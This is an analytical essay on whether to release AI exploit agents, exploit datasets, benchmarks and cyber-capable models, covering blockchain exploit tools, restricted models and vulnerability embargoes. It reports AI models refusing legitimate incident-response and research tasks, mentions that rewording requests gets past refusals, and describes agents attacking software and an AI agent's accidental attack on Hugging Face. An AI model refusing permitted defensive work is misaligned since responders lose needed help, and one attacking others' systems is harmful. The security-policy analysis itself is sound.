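Developers of the older exploit generators had to decide whether to publish a method, a program and the exploits it produced. Developers of language model agents have more to decide, because they can release a single exploit, a dataset of exploits, an agent's code, a benchmark or a model, and the reasons for releasing one may not justify releasing another.

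### Single exploits

Xiao and colleagues scanned new smart contracts in October 2025, found two unreported flaws and tried to warn the developers. They used contact details left in the first contract's source code but got no reply. They found no way to contact the second contract's developer, which they say is common because blockchains are anonymous. They therefore could not coordinate disclosure with either developer.

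The team began arranging with SEAL, a blockchain security group, to rescue the first contract's funds. Meanwhile an anonymous outsider withdrew the money and returned it to its owners. A thief exploited the second contract. The researchers' post includes exploit code for both flaws.

The researchers said they tested exploits only in simulators, as a precaution against real-world harm. That kept them from doing damage themselves, but it does not control what readers do with the code. The better defence of publishing it is that the money at risk in the first contract was already gone, and a thief had already taken the second contract's fees. Both mistakes were also simple enough that a description reveals almost as much as the code. The remaining risk is to other contracts with the same mistakes, since attackers often reuse old methods.

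### A dataset of 196 attacks

Wang and colleagues describe a dataset of 196 past attacks on nine blockchains. Each entry is a small software project with a working exploit and a command for running it. They included an attack only if TxRay's proof of concept ran and passed all its checks. They suggest using the dataset to test attack detectors and tools that look for flaws, and to train security models. They address misuse in one sentence, calling automated reproduction "a double-edged sword" that can speed up both researchers and attackers, but do not explain why the benefits would outweigh the risk.

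The paper publishes TxRay's design, shortened versions of its agents' instructions, and detailed accounts of two runs. It says that each incident "is distributed" as a runnable project, but this may not mean that the public can download the dataset.

Publicly releasing most of the 196 entries would add little risk. The team's tests on past attacks produced 137 of them, all for attacks listed in DeFiHackLabs, which already publishes PoCs for them. TxRay's versions might be easier to adapt, because more of them avoid the original attacker's values. The other 59 need more care, since TxRay's PoC may be the first public one and similar contracts may still hold money. The developers could release the 137 at once and check for similar contracts before releasing the rest.

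The suggested uses also have drawbacks. A dataset of working exploits can train a model to attack as well as to defend, and it will become less useful for testing later models if they learn from it.

### The code of APE, STING and A1

Wang and colleagues report that neither APE nor STING, the two older tools for copying exploits, is open source. They say this is why they could compare the tools with TxRay only on older attacks, which may have been in the training data of TxRay's model. The lack of a public release may not fully explain this limit for APE, because Kaihua Qin, who co-wrote the TxRay paper, was the lead author of the APE paper.

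Wang and colleagues do not say why the older teams kept their code private. Safety is a plausible reason in APE's case, since the tool copies any profitable transaction and a user could turn it on ordinary traders. The case for withholding STING is weaker, because it is a defensive tool and its published method already describes the clues it uses to recognise an attacker's contract, such as whether the money came through Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Attackers can try to avoid these clues without seeing the code.

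The developers of A1, which looks for flaws in contracts without a record of an attack, said in a July 2025 draft of their paper that they planned to make the code open source. They later removed the statement, according to The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025). Liyi Zhou, one of the two developers, said they were "not yet sure whether it's the right move" because A1 is powerful and might give attackers an economic advantage.

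Gervais and Zhou illustrate that advantage with scans costing $3 each. An attacker who steals $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans. Someone who uses the same tool but reports the flaw for a 10 per cent bounty receives $10,000, enough for about 3,300.

Operators protecting their own contracts do not share this disadvantage, and Zhou advised project teams to monitor theirs continuously with tools like A1. Withholding the code makes that harder. Speed also matters. In the developers' simulation, starting the analysis a week late reduced A1's chance of finishing before the real attack from 46.5 to 21 per cent, even with its best model.

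The January 2026 version of the paper has an appendix to help others rebuild A1. It prints the model's instructions and outlines the program that controls the model. As in 2008, publishing the method without the tool mainly holds back people who cannot rebuild the tool. These may include small projects that need it, although a coding agent could now do much of the rebuilding.

### SCONE-bench

Xiao and colleagues released their benchmark of 405 exploited contracts and said the full harness, the software that runs agents and checks their exploits, would follow within weeks. They acknowledged the risk of misuse but argued that attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently". They wrote that releasing the benchmark would help defenders test and fix contracts before attackers exploited them.

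Releasing the list of contracts is easy to defend because it came from a public collection of past attacks. The harness could help an attacker more. It lets developers run the agent on a new contract before deploying it, but someone could also run the agent on another person's contract, as the researchers did in simulation.

The average net profit in their own scan was $109 per exploit, which was not a very strong incentive at the time. But costs were falling quickly. Across four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by 70.2 per cent. A1 also shows that building such a tool need not cost much. Gervais and Zhou spent about $335 on model fees for all 432 test runs, not counting their own labour.

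The incentive argument is therefore persuasive for organised groups with engineers. It applies less to people who would use a finished tool but could not build one. Ollmann warned in 2008 that criminals would adopt an exploit generator if somebody else paid to develop it, and the same could happen with a public harness.

The benchmark SCONE-bench scores agents by the money they take, which reveals differences that a pass-or-fail score would hide. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked more of the places where the same flaw applied. The score is useful for estimating harm, but an attacker could also use it to develop a more profitable agent. Releasing the harness would be easier to justify with evidence that it helps defenders more than inexperienced attackers.

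### Restricted and vetted models

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. According to Techzine, the company gave a select group access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison supported the decision, writing in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark* (2026) that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". The model later exploited both smart contracts and Windows, which supports his view.

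A restriction of this kind depends on choosing the right defenders. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. By contrast, a reader's comment on Schneier's blog quotes Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, as saying that small maintainers did not have frontier models to help them, and that his team "could use access now". Many companies depend on code that such volunteers maintain, so excluding the volunteers can leave larger organisations exposed too.

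The protection is also temporary. Barry estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Defenders with early access have to find important flaws, fix them and install the patches before attackers can download a comparable model.

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for wider access to advanced cyber abilities, but not unrestricted release. It opposes confining them to a few selected organisations. It says that because software is used everywhere, defenders everywhere need the models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted users access for security work. SecurityWeek reports that security vendors can build GPT-5.5 into their own products through this programme, and that more than 30 open-source projects have joined a related programme, Patch the Planet.

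Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of work with one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The security firm reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. It had assigned dozens of engineers to the work, so these figures do not measure what a volunteer could do with model access alone. The firm says maintainers already struggled to separate real flaws from convincing false reports.

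OpenAI similarly argues that a vulnerability report protects nobody until someone confirms the flaw and users install a fix. That weakens the case for wide access by itself, because finding flaws faster may only lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be confirmed and fixed. Wider access also lets more people misuse or leak what they find, as happened with Microsoft's programme for sharing flaws with security companies. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a security argument, because it sells access to its models.

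### Refusals and removed training data

A developer can also release a model widely and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals can block legitimate work. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

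In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison quotes the Hugging Face staff's complaint that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. They did not know which model the attacker had used, but pointed out that no usage policy had constrained it.

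Refusals also affect research. GPT-5.1 refused about half the tasks in one smart contract test, which may have lowered its measured ability. Vetted access can address this problem by taking account of who is asking. But organisations need approval before an emergency, because responders can't wait for a background check while an attacker is still in their systems.

Developers of open-weight models have less control, since users can run and modify the models on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights.

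This method may leave a lot of ability intact, because much of exploit development is ordinary programming, such as reading code and correcting errors, which a useful coding model also has to learn. Rewording a request can get past a refusal but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. However, anyone with the weights could train the model further on attack material, and a large public dataset of exploits would make this easier. Any loss of ability also affects defenders, who may have to build an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

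### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's plan

Developers also have to decide what to do with the flaws that their models find. In August 2026 the security companies Calif and Wiz, both using AI, independently found the same critical flaw in PHP, and Wiz found a second. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the flaws could let attackers run code on websites that use PHP, which by some estimates make up more than 70 per cent of all sites.

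According to Wiz's timeline, quoted in Willison (2026), Wiz found its first flaw on 19 August and within two days had confirmed attacks that required no login on Drupal and WordPress, two popular systems for running websites. It reported both flaws on 24 August. PHP's maintainers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released the patches on 21 October. Finding a flaw and testing an attack took days, but the fix came 58 days after the report, and 28 of those days passed before the acknowledgement. Some preparation may have started earlier, since OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of joint work with maintainers, researchers and security providers.

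The companies tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready. Krazit thinks they almost succeeded but that the process broke down at the last moment. Many sites went offline as a precaution, and Krazit's article links to a report that a proof-of-concept exploit was public and attacks were starting.

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a process for similar cases. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

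1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced models to look for related flaws and ways round the fix.
2. Affected organisations get time to prepare. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, while a security vendor writes filters to block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and disclosure plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
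5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The maintainers make the final decision about who is told early. OpenAI suggests considering an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient would get only what its job requires, which might be a description of how an attack looks in network logs or, at most, a working proof of concept. This is a form of vetted access to a single exploit, and it would help people who write attack signatures.

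Every extra recipient could leak. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, with ten recipients and about 63 per cent with 100. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and it has asked for advice on how to weigh wide notice against this risk. Under its plan, the responders would reconsider the timetable after a leak, an attack or a public patch that revealed the flaw, or if slow progress on the fix was increasing the danger to users.

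Few flaws could receive this much attention. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. OpenAI intends the plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. It already had a general policy for reporting flaws in other people's software, which OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) justified by predicting that such disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable.

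OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. It imagines scanning the whole internet continuously and either alerting a site's owner or fixing the system automatically. The outsider who rescued the first contract's funds did something similar without permission, and it worked out well. But an automatic fix could break a system whose owner didn't know about the fix.

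### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Open-source projects find this hard because they usually discuss and review code in public. After probes began within minutes of the OCaml fix, Madhavapeddy argued that projects had to change how they respond. Willison wrote that such rapid discovery appeared incompatible with existing embargoes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the proposed remedy as faster patching and release. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy also suggested developing fixes privately and having large web networks filter out attacks until users can install a patch.

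Another reader, Clive Robinson, went further and argued that any warning detailed enough to be useful also shows an attacker's agent where to search. He added that even if the warning stays secret, a sudden change in what the developers are working on can reveal the flaw.

The PHP case is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Many organisations, including government agencies, knew about the flaws, yet the embargo held almost until the patches came out. The OCaml developers had already shared their fix when the probes began, so their experience mainly shows the danger of discussing a fix in public. The Firefox experiments support the same conclusion, since the agents worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Projects could shorten the time between publishing and shipping a security fix by preparing it in private, but fewer people would then review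 it.

Releasing fixes faster also has risks. Hendrix and Faler list November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. An organisation that has had such an outage may wait longer before installing the next patch.

But an embargo cannot stop somebody else from finding the same flaw. Calif and Wiz both found one of the PHP flaws in August, and both had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If many people run similar models on the same code, the flaws in it may not stay secret for long, even if nobody leaks them.

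Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, argues that disclosure still needs a human process based on trust, despite AI's speed. Embargoes could be shorter under such a process, because people may be able to decide sooner whom to tell and when. In the PHP case, the first delay to examine is the 28 days before the maintainers acknowledged the reports.

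## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Developers of exploit agents often defend their decisions with arguments from the older debate. The team behind SCONE-bench expected attackers to build such tools anyway. The developers of A1 published their method but kept the program private, as Brumley and colleagues had in 2008. The underlying argument is one of precedent. Researchers published how exploit generators worked, along with a few exploits, and no upheaval followed, so similar openness about agents should be acceptable. This depends on five premises:

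1. The ability to build exploits is in a tool, which its authors can withhold.
2. The authors know in advance which kinds of flaw the tool covers.
3. A generated exploit proves itself when it runs.
4. Disclosure leads to a fix.
5. The results stay valid until somebody develops a better method.

The history is weak evidence, because the claim that no upheaval followed is mainly one practitioner's observation and because the researchers had withheld a good deal.

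### Borrowing from computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tested a broader version of the analogy by asking whether AI researchers could adopt the norms for disclosing software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 and released them in stages, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. The team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news, published its code, arguing that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat and that secrecy would not work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

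Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway or who cannot use it. It most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders benefit only if an effective remedy exists and they have the resources to apply it widely.

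Software flaws largely pass this test. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers also have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw themselves. AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which a patch cannot change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security overall in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

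Exploit agents fit neither side of this contrast. They are AI systems, but they attack software, so the difficulty of patching social habits does not apply. Releasing an agent also differs from reporting a flaw. A vendor can use a report to fix the flaw, and the report loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch. Releasing an agent identifies no particular flaw to fix, and the agent remains useful after any one patch. The same was true of the older exploit generators, so they are a closer precedent for agents than the disclosure of individual flaws is.

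*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning to open AI models and concludes that releasing them favours attackers more than releasing ordinary software does. It calls this conclusion tentative because many factors affect the balance. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected that most studies had not compared open models with what attackers already had. They judged six of the seven risk analyses they examined to be incomplete. In their preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, because attackers already had fuzzers and defenders could use the same models.

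Others think AI research should be more like computer security, where full disclosure usually includes code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) starts from that norm and found that 36 per cent of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language-processing systems were in effect closed-source, which may give attackers time while defenders rebuild the work. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that security researchers faced legal threats before disclosure processes developed, and argues for giving AI researchers access and a clear way to report flaws. These are good arguments for letting outsiders study AI systems, but weaker ones for releasing exploit agents, because the developer of a flawed AI system can act on a report about it, whereas an exploit agent threatens software that belongs to many other people.

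### Withholding the capability

Keeping Mayhem's code private in 2012 kept its abilities from anyone who could not build a complex program-analysis system. TxRay's code would be much easier to rebuild. Wang and colleagues wrote 2,255 lines of Python to connect a commercial model to existing tools, and the model performs most of the difficult tasks. Their design still matters, because the same model did much worse with only basic instructions. Withholding the code and design would therefore have withheld something useful, but a capable programmer with access to the model could try other designs.

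Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment with agents built on two general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their target was a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and they had no public exploit to copy. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different defences and objectives. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most took less than an hour, and an Opus run that used its full allowance cost about $30. Heelan had been unimpressed by the claims for automatic exploit generation in 2011, but now expects that the amount of computation a group can buy, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits.

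Companies can still withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But withholding a general model also denies people its harmless uses, whereas AEG did only one job. Withholding a model may not offer protection for long, either. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Developers cannot recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them.

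A developer might instead avoid teaching a model to attack software. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had not intended the model to more than double its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. The company delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. A developer who trains a model to find flaws for defenders may struggle to keep it from learning to exploit them.

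### Knowing what the system can attack

Brumley and colleagues' 2008 method covered flaws that the vendor had fixed by adding a check, so someone looking at a patch could tell whether the method might work on it. *Automatic Exploit Generation* also stated clearly that its tools were designed mainly to gain control of a program and could not yet produce "weapons-grade exploits" for an arbitrary program.

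Nobody can work out a language model's range from its design in this way. TxRay has a stated scope, but the definition of an anyone-can-take opportunity only determines which incidents it should accept. Wang and colleagues learned by running it which of those incidents the model would misunderstand. Heelan's experiment had the same limitation. Its target, QuickJS, has less than about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan thought models would probably cope with larger targets, but said nobody could be sure without paying to try. Heelan asked AI companies to report how much computation they had spent attacking difficult, real software, even if they had produced no exploits.

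Whether an evaluation detects a capability also depends on the number of attempts. When Xiao and colleagues gave three Claude models 50 attempts at each of 18 fixed flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts, an evaluator who makes three attempts has a 73 per cent chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 50 will almost certainly see at least one.

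The contrast with the older tools is smaller than it looks, because users could learn from a tool's stated scope which flaws it could attempt, but not which it would manage to exploit. Heelan also suggests a rough prediction that agents should be best at tasks they can practise away from the target and check automatically, such as building an exploit. Moving through a defended network is different, because one mistake can alert the defenders and end the attack. The QuickJS experiment did not test this prediction, and a software company could not use it to work out which of its flaws were safe, because the prediction is about types of task.

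### What a working exploit proves

The earlier researchers chose a definition of an exploit before they ran their tools, but other definitions were possible. *Automatic Exploit Generation* notes that a company might count only attacks that take over a system, while an intelligence agency might also include information leaks and a safety board might include attacks that stop a critical service.

An agent's exploit can be just as convincing if the test is strict. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a program counted as an exploit of Firefox's JavaScript engine only if it read a random secret from a file that should have been out of reach, and worked on the unpatched version but not on the patched one. This success check applies the 2008 definition. Heelan considers exploit development ideal for agents partly because such checks are fast and need no human judge.

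An exploit proves less when the agent writes its own check, as TxRay does, or when the check tests only the outcome. Two of KASS's failed exploits passed a check of the second kind.

Copying raises a separate difficulty. A copied exploit may work perfectly and prove that the flaw is exploitable, but it doesn't prove that the agent could have worked out how to exploit it. Constraint solvers gave little reason for this doubt, but agents copy readily when the material is available. Use of the attacker's contract and use of the attacker's values each accounted for 24 per cent of the reasons that TxRay's final agent gave for rejecting PoCs. A copied exploit can still serve a thief, but a researcher who counts it as original work will overestimate what the agent could do with a new flaw.

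### Flaws that stay open

Shevlane and Dafoe's case for disclosing software flaws assumes that vendors can make a patch and distribute it easily. This is often untrue of smart contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) studied 32,186 proxy contracts on Ethereum and found that only 583 (1.8 per cent) had ever switched to new code. Upgrading can also create problems, and *The Dark Side of Upgrades* covers 37 incidents connected with it.

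Copied code inflates counts of vulnerable contracts. *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (2019) found only 51 distinct vulnerable contracts among those that other contracts had created automatically, but more than 2.2 million when duplicates were counted. Many of those probably held no money. The study's figures for a single game, Fomo3D, are easier to interpret. Of its 253 clones, 213 had the same flaw as the original.

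Ordinary programs share code too. Brumley and colleagues found that 84 per cent of Microsoft's security updates in 2006 changed libraries, which many programs can use. One update to a shared library can protect all the programs on a computer that use it, but each copied contract needs separate attention, and its operator may not know that another project has just lost money through the same code.

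Attackers can quickly reuse an exploit against other projects with the same flaw. On 20 July 2023 someone attacked Utopia, a project on BNB Smart Chain, and seven hours later an almost identical attack hit FFIST, another project with the same faulty function. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the case in *DeFiScreener* to argue for searching contracts for code that resembles past targets. Their tool identified 14 of 17 attacks in a test meant to represent new ones, and they think auditors could have used it during those seven hours to stop the second attack. It might well have identified FFIST as vulnerable, but the operators would still have needed a way to pause the contract or move the money.

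It is unclear whether an unfixable flaw calls for more secrecy or less. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) considers this question for AI systems, whose flaws can be impossible to patch. One participant in the discussions behind the paper suggested that secrecy might be more desirable in such cases, because disclosure without a patch makes attacks more likely. The opposing argument is that temporary secrecy is useful mainly because it encourages the vendor to write a patch, so it has little purpose when no patch is possible.

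The case for keeping a flaw in a smart contract secret depends on whether anyone can still protect the money. If an operator can pause the contract or a rescuer can empty it safely, a short period of secrecy gives them time to act, even without a patch, and its length should depend on how long the rescue takes. If neither is possible, users may have to withdraw their own money. They will do so only if somebody warns them, and the warning will reach thieves at the same time.

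Unfixable flaws also exist outside blockchains. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have to wait for a maintenance period or depend on one vendor for updates. Blockchains differ only in degree, but the difference is large because a contract's code and money are open to everyone and a successful theft is usually irreversible.

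### How much a public transaction already gives away

An agent that rebuilds a past attack may add little to what other attackers could already learn, because the original attacker has put the seed transaction on a public record. Cai and colleagues count more than 750 attacks in three years that repeated previously disclosed exploits, with combined losses of about $2 billion. More than 37 per cent of the original attacks led to between two and ten copies. The original attackers may have carried out some of the repeats themselves, but the figures suggest that attackers did not need tools like TxRay to copy one another.

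In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers already possess the knowledge. The two researchers do reject the similar excuse that a paper adds only a little to existing research, and they say researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. But researchers could not remove a seed transaction from the record by showing restraint, so it is reasonable to treat the transaction as part of the baseline.

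However, a public record of an attack does not necessarily give people a working exploit. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured more than 300 attacks in *From Transactions to Exploits*, the paper that introduced TracExp. On average, the full record of an attack involved 17 contracts and contained over 770,000 instructions and more than 1,700 calls between contracts. Many of the attacks had no public PoC. An agent therefore helps most when people can run it and use its output but could not have reconstructed the attack themselves.

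The uplift also depends on the target. An exploit is worth almost nothing to a thief if the first attack emptied the contract, but it can be worth a lot if a copy of the contract elsewhere still holds money. In the live run, TxRay typically took about an hour to produce a PoC. The attacks on Utopia and FFIST were seven hours apart, so a thief would have had about six hours left to find the second project and adapt the exploit to it, neither of which TxRay does.

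Defenders can also use the same record. Cai and colleagues released the code and data for their tool, which turns a known attack into a rule for detecting similar ones. It found 56 previously unreported attacks involving more than $1.5 million.

A proof-of-concept exploit for an old attack on an empty contract is not much cause for worry, because the attack is already on the public record. That record is a weak reason to release a tool that can turn any new attack into working code. The new attack will also be on the public record when somebody uses the tool, but few people will have the skill to read it.

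### Results that a new model can change

When Mayhem failed to exploit a program in 2012, it would probably keep failing until somebody improved the method. With agents, changing the model alone can change the result. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox tests, with the same tools and information, Claude Opus 4.5 produced crashes from two of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 from 11 and Mythos Preview from 14. Mythos Preview came only about five months after Opus 4.5.

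A working exploit remains proof that the model could attack that version of the program, even after the vendor fixes the flaw, but a failure is little evidence of what the next model can do. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. Their low estimate of the risk assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with an open-weight model show that the 2024 estimate is out of date, but the method of comparing a model with the existing alternatives is still sound.

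The speed of change also affects the risks of releasing an agent's code. Someone who obtained AEG in 2011 would have needed considerable expertise to strengthen it, whereas someone with an exploit agent's code may only have to connect it to a newer model. A1's developers had already run their system with six models. The code could also become less important, because newer models may need less help from it. In either case, a developer cannot settle the risks of release by testing the agent once with the models available at the time.

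### What carries over

The rule of estimating attackers' abilities conservatively also applies to language model agents, because it never depended on constraint solvers. *Automatic Exploit Generation* acknowledged that its tools were limited but still advised defenders to consider that attackers might have such tools. This advice has proved sounder than the expectation that automation would make little difference. For agents, a conservative estimate has to allow for the next model and for an attacker who can afford more attempts than the evaluator made.

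The time between a fix and its installation matters as much as it did in 2008. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those computers received the update. Brumley and colleagues had objected to delays of about a day. But organisations stagger updates partly to catch faulty ones, so sending every patch to everyone at once would also be risky. For copied contracts, the equivalent period runs from the first attack until somebody has secured the last copy that holds money.

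The gap between a bug and a working exploit also still matters, although it offers less protection than it once did. In 2008, Halvar Flake distinguished between triggering a flaw and exploiting it, and that distinction now separates one model from another. In Xiao and colleagues' Windows test, Opus 4.8 caused crashes through 15 flaws and Mythos Preview through 18, but only Mythos Preview ever gained full control of the computer.
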